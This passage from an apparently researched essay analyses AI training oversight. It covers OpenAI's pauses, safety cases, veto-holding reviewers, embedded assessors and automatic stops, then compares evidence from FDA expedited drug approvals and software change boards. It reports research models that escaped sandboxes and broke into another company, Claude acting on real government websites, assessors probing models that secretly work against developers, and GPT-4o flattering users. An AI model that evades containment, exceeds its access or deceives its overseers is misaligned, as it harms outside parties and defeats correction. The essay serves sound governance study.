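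The gate came before broad internal use, so it did not cover training. Eleven days after Lehane's article, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The public apparently learned of it on 29 September, more than a week after it began. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report from that date, describes the announcement as made earlier that day.

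Both pauses show that OpenAI was willing to interrupt valuable work. But the company's own leaders made both decisions after trouble had started, and different leaders might have carried on.

### A safety case for each training run

During the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for reviewing training before it starts. Safety cases normally concern deployment (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), but OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before anyone starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the company will ever release the model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

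The fullest account of the procedure comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site:

1. The training team argues that the run is safe. It has to cover how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does.
2. Another member of staff writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
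3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. The run pauses automatically if a high-priority alert goes unanswered for too long. If staff discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

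The senior leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI wants to keep tamper-proof records of its agents' actions and to publish its findings after investigating a serious incident. It was still implementing these recommendations in September.

The dissent report is probably the best part. It gives one person the job of disagreeing, which is easier than volunteering to disagree with colleagues who want to get started. But it would be useless if the reviewers did not read it, and the Nimrod's independent adviser signed off a safety case without reading the reports behind it.

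The automatic pause applies only to unanswered alerts. Staff answered the June alert, investigated it and made the wrong decision, so the pause would not have stopped the test. OpenAI's August rule is stricter because it requires staff to show that an alert is false. The company would be safer if it applied that standard to training runs as well.

### How independent the reviewers are

At least two of the three reviewers lead research, so they have strong reasons to want a run to go ahead. The head of safety is further from the work but is still part of the company's management. None of them is an independent reviewer in the sense the Columbia investigators meant.

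The veto makes this less of a problem than it would be on a committee that votes. Two enthusiastic research leaders can't outvote a worried head of safety, so the arrangement works if just one reviewer is willing to say no. The veto also gives safety staff more power over training than they had over releases under the 2025 policy, which let the chief executive decide without the advisory group.

Three reviewers still provide less protection than they appear to. If each has an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw and they judge independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. But they could all miss it almost half the time if they depend on the same safety case and ask the same experts about it.

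The independence of the head of safety partly depends on who does the technical work. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson told TNW that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). If they do, the head of safety can call on experts who don't answer to the research managers, and can back them with a veto.

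卜 names the people who can stop a run but nobody who can grant an exception or overrule a veto. OpenAI should publicly settle who has those powers, given the argument over who had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review by its safety board. A sensible rule would require every exception to have an end date and the agreement of all reviewers, since letting one reviewer grant an exception alone would defeat the purpose of giving the others a veto.

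The guidelines also give internal overseers, such as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit foundation's board, access to the safety cases. The committee's members are further from the work than any research manager. Not For Private Gain quotes trial testimony from the chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed. The committee will have to act much faster to have the same effect on a training run that it learns about from a safety case.

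In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that better reviewers would solve the problem, because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling argument that a model capable of great harm is safe. Westover expects reviewers to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to approve, so companies may continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Westover also objects that reviews tied to deployment come too late and do not address the danger that someone will steal a model or the methods for building it.

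OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the objection about timing, because they apply to training. The objection about judgement is harder to answer. The people who assessed the Nimrod had decades of engineering knowledge to draw on and still produced a safety case that reassured people without protecting them. But a weak safety case can expose simple omissions even if it can't prove that a model is safe. Even without a mature science of AI risk, a reviewer can ask whether anyone is monitoring the cybersecurity tests.

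Westover would prefer cruder rules, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. An inspector could check such a rule more easily than a long argument about a model's intentions. But the rule would also hold back harmless research that a working safety case would allow.

### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI described its full set of checks on 18 November. A model now goes through a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The main protection changes at each stage:

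| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes and training without live internet access |
| Internal deployment | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| External deployment | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment at scale |

OpenAI's strongest models continually test the research sandboxes for weaknesses. A training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, and a central system then stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

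The automatic stop is more valuable than the 35-second limit. In July, OpenAI began stopping the tests 11 days after the agents reached the internet. Nearly all of that time passed before anyone saw a reason to stop the tests, so a faster switch would have shortened the delay by minutes at most.

The review before internal use closes the largest gap in the old arrangement because it covers models that will never reach a customer. It would not have prevented the July incident by itself, since that model was still in research. The safety case and the controls on research have to prevent incidents at that stage.

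### The outside assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, whose staff would work inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they would evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
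|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour |

These subjects are useful, and the assessors can examine material that outsiders rarely see. Within its chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and can search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Transluce can read the models' unedited reasoning, records of past training runs and documents from safety cases.

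Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* clearly states the restrictions on the pilot. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides whether to grant any extra access they request, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete report. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space.

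The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The July incident came from such a model. If Transluce found a similar danger, it could tell the committee but not the public, so outsiders would again depend on OpenAI to disclose it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation of the July incident, but only after the harm had reached another company. Even that investigation had limits, which Jackson and Ford (2026) called "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

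Critics have focused on access to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager for ignoring an alert is unlikely to accept those terms.

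OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". The criticism can still hold, because assessors can have deep access to a model but very little access to the people who decided how to use it.

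In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce supports this view by describing its own access as not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thought that Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence but also that the two companies have been close.

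Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm it. None of the four assessors can veto a training run, so their influence depends on whether someone with a veto reads their findings in time. Transluce's six weeks were not due to begin until early December.

### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

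On 9 October, Anthropic reported a similar problem, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Although it judged the impact minimal, it adopted a simpler rule than OpenAI's and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A blanket suspension needs no safety case and leaves a hurried manager little to interpret. But it makes some tests less realistic, and a model that behaves well offline may behave differently when it can reach real websites. The suspension also covered only evaluations, although some of the actions had happened while staff were using Claude for other work.

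OpenAI's rule for frontier training is similar, but it adds reviewers, monitoring and an automatic stop in case the barrier fails. Those additions are worth having, because the agents in OpenAI's July tests reached the internet even though they were not supposed to.

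## Does faster review cause more failures? Evidence from larger samples

Outsiders know how OpenAI supervised its research models in July 2026 mainly because some of those models broke into another company. Most evidence about bypassing review also emerges after something goes wrong. Investigators rarely write reports about fast projects that quietly worked, so a collection of accident reports can make bypassing review look more dangerous than it is, while a collection of legends about the Skunk Works can make it look safer.

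Suppose investigators study 30 failures and find that 20 of them came through a fast route. That sounds damning, but it fits both of these invented organisations:

| | Fast projects | Fast failures | Normal projects | Normal failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation A | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Organisation B | 200 | 20 (10%) | 1,000 | 10 (1%) |

The fast route is safer than the standard route in A and ten times as dangerous in B. The accident files would look the same in both, so distinguishing A from B requires knowing how many projects didn't fail.

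Failure rates can mislead because nobody assigns projects to the fast route at random. NASA's planetary missions failed more often than its Earth-orbiting ones, but they were also harder. GAO's figures on fast weapons programmes measure delivery, not safety. Drug approvals and software changes offer better data because there are many similar decisions to compare and somebody usually records the outcomes.

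### Drugs that reached patients sooner

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted three kinds of later safety event: withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and safety communications. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent, had at least one. Only three were withdrawals. The abstract, which katheride reprints in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, gives these rates after adjustment for the drugs' other characteristics:

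| Characteristic | Rate of safety events relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric drug | 3.78 | 1.77–8.06 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15–4.21 |
| Biologic (made from living cells) | 1.93 | 1.06–3.52 |
| Approval close to the FDA's deadline | 1.90 | 1.19–3.05 |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24–0.87 |

In the last row, the drugs with the shortest reviews had fewer than half as many events, which doesn't fit the view that longer reviews are safer. This is probably because reviewers have few questions about a drug with clean results and approve it quickly, not because short reviews made the drugs safer.

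Accelerated approval reduces the evidence needed before a drug is approved, rather than the time reviewers spend reading it. The FDA accepts evidence about a stand-in for the real benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer, and asks for the missing studies later. By contrast, drugs whose reviews run up against a deadline may have all the usual evidence but a hurried final decision.

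Downing's team wrote that the findings "should be interpreted cautiously" (quoted in Healio, 2017). One reason is that they counted FDA actions, not injured patients. Joseph Ross, a co-author, told The Hospitalist that safety communications show the agency "is doing a good job" of monitoring new drugs. If the FDA watches some drugs more closely, it will issue more warnings about them even if they are no more dangerous than others.

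Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) provide some newer evidence of this in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. They found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69 percent. The 36 included 12 of the 13 drugs whose FDA-required follow-up studies included safety analyses, but only 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for safety analyses of the more worrying drugs, but people also find more problems when they look for them.

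The 69 percent also needs a comparison, but Mooghali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* followed 37 cancer drugs for longer, whatever their route to market, and found that 35 had gained at least one new warning, which makes 69 percent look unremarkable.

Studies with a proper comparison still tend to find a difference. The review *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* describes a cohort of 382 drugs. Those approved through an expedited route averaged 0.94 safety changes to the label per year, compared with 0.68 for those approved through the standard route. Changes to the most serious sections of the label were 48 percent more frequent for the expedited drugs. But *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of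 medicines for rare diseases, shows that such a gap can shrink when other factors are considered. Drugs with priority review, a faster queue for important medicines, had more severe safety problems in the raw comparison. When the researchers considered several factors together, the ones that stood out were long-term use and having a boxed warning from the start.

The kind of evidence missing at approval matters. *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials* (Shepshelovich and Amir, 2018) reports that cancer drugs approved without randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, more often needed label changes for common side effects. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compared early and updated reports of the same trials. The early reports gave rougher estimates of a drug's relative harm, and those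 estimates tended to be too low.

*US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found that, for 57 approved uses outside cancer, accelerated approval had brought drugs to patients about four and a half years sooner. Three-quarters of these uses later converted to regular approval, and none was withdrawn for safety reasons, though the FDA often added boxed warnings. One in five of the confirmatory trials failed to meet the agency's requirements. Someone with a fatal illness and no other treatment could reasonably accept the extra risk to get a drug sooner, but someone with a mild condition probably shouldn't.

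### Approvals just before a deadline

Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. That year Congress let it collect fees from drug companies in exchange for meeting review deadlines for nine drugs out of ten. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved shortly before these deadlines with all the others. It reported severe safety problems, meaning a boxed warning or a withdrawal, in 14 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second.

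The FDA challenged their data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the agency had "missed a whole bunch" in its own records, and he put the raw data online. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 drugs and 5 percent of 226.

The conclusion held, but it rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the dispute over a handful of warnings mattered. If four of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the shares would have been 11 and 7 percent.

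A later study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), is more convincing. It first checked whether the deadlines had changed the FDA's behaviour. Priority drugs had a six-month limit. Among those still waiting, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

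Among the 337 drugs followed, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning as other drugs. If 5 percent of other drugs get such a warning, about 15 percent of those approved just before a deadline would. Their odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high, but this estimate is less reliable because withdrawals are so rare.

The association could arise because difficult drugs use up all the available review time and easy ones don't. To check this, the researchers also compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs that had taken a similar time before 1992, when there was no deadline. The association held, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out every other difference between the groups.

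The researchers suspect that the harm arises late in the review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, staff complained of a "rush to finalize drug labels". Drugs under the deadline system were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. There is weaker evidence that committees were skipped most often right before a deadline, a result that was statistically significant in only one of two models.

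If they are right, the deadline caused harm even though it didn't remove any formal test. The FDA had the same data about the drug but less time to discuss what doctors should be told about it. The researchers still think the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

### Software changes and approval boards

Many companies require a change advisory board, a committee from outside the development team, to approve changes to their software. DORA, a research programme at Google, has studied for years whether this works. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* concludes that formal approval by outsiders slows teams down, and finds no evidence that it lowers the change fail rate, the share of changes that go wrong in use. Slow approval may even raise that rate, because teams save up changes and release them in bigger, riskier batches.

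DORA recommends that a colleague review each change as part of the daily work, with automated tests to catch faults early and extra scrutiny for risky changes. It also recommends making the ordinary route fast enough for emergencies. Cloudflare could have benefited from such a route in 2019, when its engineers were sending routine firewall changes through an emergency channel.

These conclusions come from surveys in which DORA asks people who work in software how their teams operate and how well things go. DORA then looks for statistical associations between the answers. The same person usually reports both the practice and the result, so someone who resents the approval board may also report worse results. Google, which runs DORA, also sells tools for automated software delivery.

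Causation could also run the other way, since DORA itself observes that organisations often add approvals after a run of failures. If failure-prone teams set up boards, and the boards brought their failure rate down to the average, a survey would find no connection between boards and failures, even though the boards had helped.

Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* repeats the popular statistic that organisations with formal outside approval are 2.6 times as likely to be "low performers". This statistic is weaker than it sounds, because DORA's measures of performance include how quickly and how often a team releases software. A process that delays releases will lower a team's ranking almost by definition. The finding about the change fail rate doesn't have this problem. An earlier analysis of surveys from 2014 to 2017, which Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards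 Don't Work* quotes, also found no correlation between outside approval and the change fail rate.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had company records to work with. It analysed more than a million software changes that financial firms made in 2019. Out-Law News' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives the share that led to an incident:

| Type of change | Share leading to an incident |
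|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% |
| Major changes | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% |

Emergency changes, the kind most likely to get a shortened review, failed no more often than other changes. The FCA thought firms might be more careful when they know they are taking a risk. Emergency fixes may also be small. Investment Executive's *Digital glitches get stitches* reports that firms with less old technology had both fewer emergency changes and more success with them. The figures don't prove that an emergency route is harmless, but they are evidence against the idea that it always causes more failures.

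The FCA also found that the boards approved over 90 percent of major changes, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) notes that some boards had not rejected any. The approval rate may be high because teams fix their mistakes before going to the board. The FCA suggested another explanation, that the boards worked more like "flight control", keeping changes from colliding with one another (Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*), which is useful but is not a safety check.

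A review can therefore be slow without being effective. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A board that holds each change for two weeks and then approves them all stops no faults. A ten-minute automated test that catches 15 of the 20 is far better, even though it looks less serious. Effective governance did seem to help the financial firms, since those with well-established arrangements had more successful changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports the same pattern from a separate survey, in which good change management was associated with more reliable systems but sending every change to a board was not.

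### When AI writes the changes

AI now produces code faster than many teams can check it. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative material. It describes AI as an amplifier that strengthens strong organisations and magnifies the problems of weak ones. A year earlier, teams that used more AI had reported delivering less. In 2025, such teams reported delivering more but still had more unstable releases, according to RedMonk (2025).

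DORA's finding describes what a person with higher AI adoption "will report", so it has the usual limits of survey data. The models have also improved a lot since then. But evidence from 2026 still points to review as the bottleneck. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes teams under pressure to keep up with reviews and worried about reliability. A DORA report from May warned that AI without good engineering "just scales your problems", as summarized in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

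InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the music service responded to the increase by changing its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to undo bad releases. This was sensible even if AI's code is as good as a person's. If 1.6 percent of changes cause an incident, doubling the number of changes doubles the number of incidents. Reviewers working the same hours also have half as long for each change, so a company's review can become weaker even if its procedure stays the same.

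### What carries over to weapons, aircraft and AI models

DORA's advice to release small changes often makes sense because most software faults show up quickly and engineers can reverse them. A drug's faults take much longer to appear. In Downing's study the median time to the first safety event was 4.2 years, by which time many patients had taken the drug. The FDA can stop sales but can't undo the injuries. Aircraft are more like drugs than software in this respect. The Nimrod flew for 17 years with its permanent refuelling system before the fire. Any air force would have to ground its aircraft at the 1.5 percent incident rate that a bank can tolerate.

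The finding about boards applies only partly to safety assurance. DORA thinks that outside approvers often fail because they are too far from the work to understand it. This was true of the Nimrod's independent adviser, who signed off without reading the reports. It is less true of the Aerospace Corporation, whose engineers check rockets in detail. A weapons programme therefore shouldn't drop its independent testers on the evidence that a bank's review committee approves every change.

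The deadline effect seems more likely to carry over to other fields, because its suspected cause has little to do with chemistry. People facing a deadline will cut the discussion that comes last, whether they are approving a drug, a spacecraft or a language model. The size of the effect could be very different in each case.

Some AI failures can be caught early and reversed, but others can't. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users, they were annoyed within days and the company could restore the old version, so staged release and quick rollback suited that problem well. Neither would help much if a model taught someone to make a biological weapon. A developer also can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download.

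Nobody is likely to get statistics as good as the FDA's for the most serious failures. A study needs roughly 430 projects on each route to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a fast route doubles the failure rate from 5 to 10 percent. GAO had 40 middle tier weapons programmes to examine. To have the same chance of detecting an increase from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a study needs more than 23,000 projects on each route.

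An organisation with too few projects to compare can still test its reviewers. It can plant known faults in some of the designs or safety cases it sends them and count how many they find.
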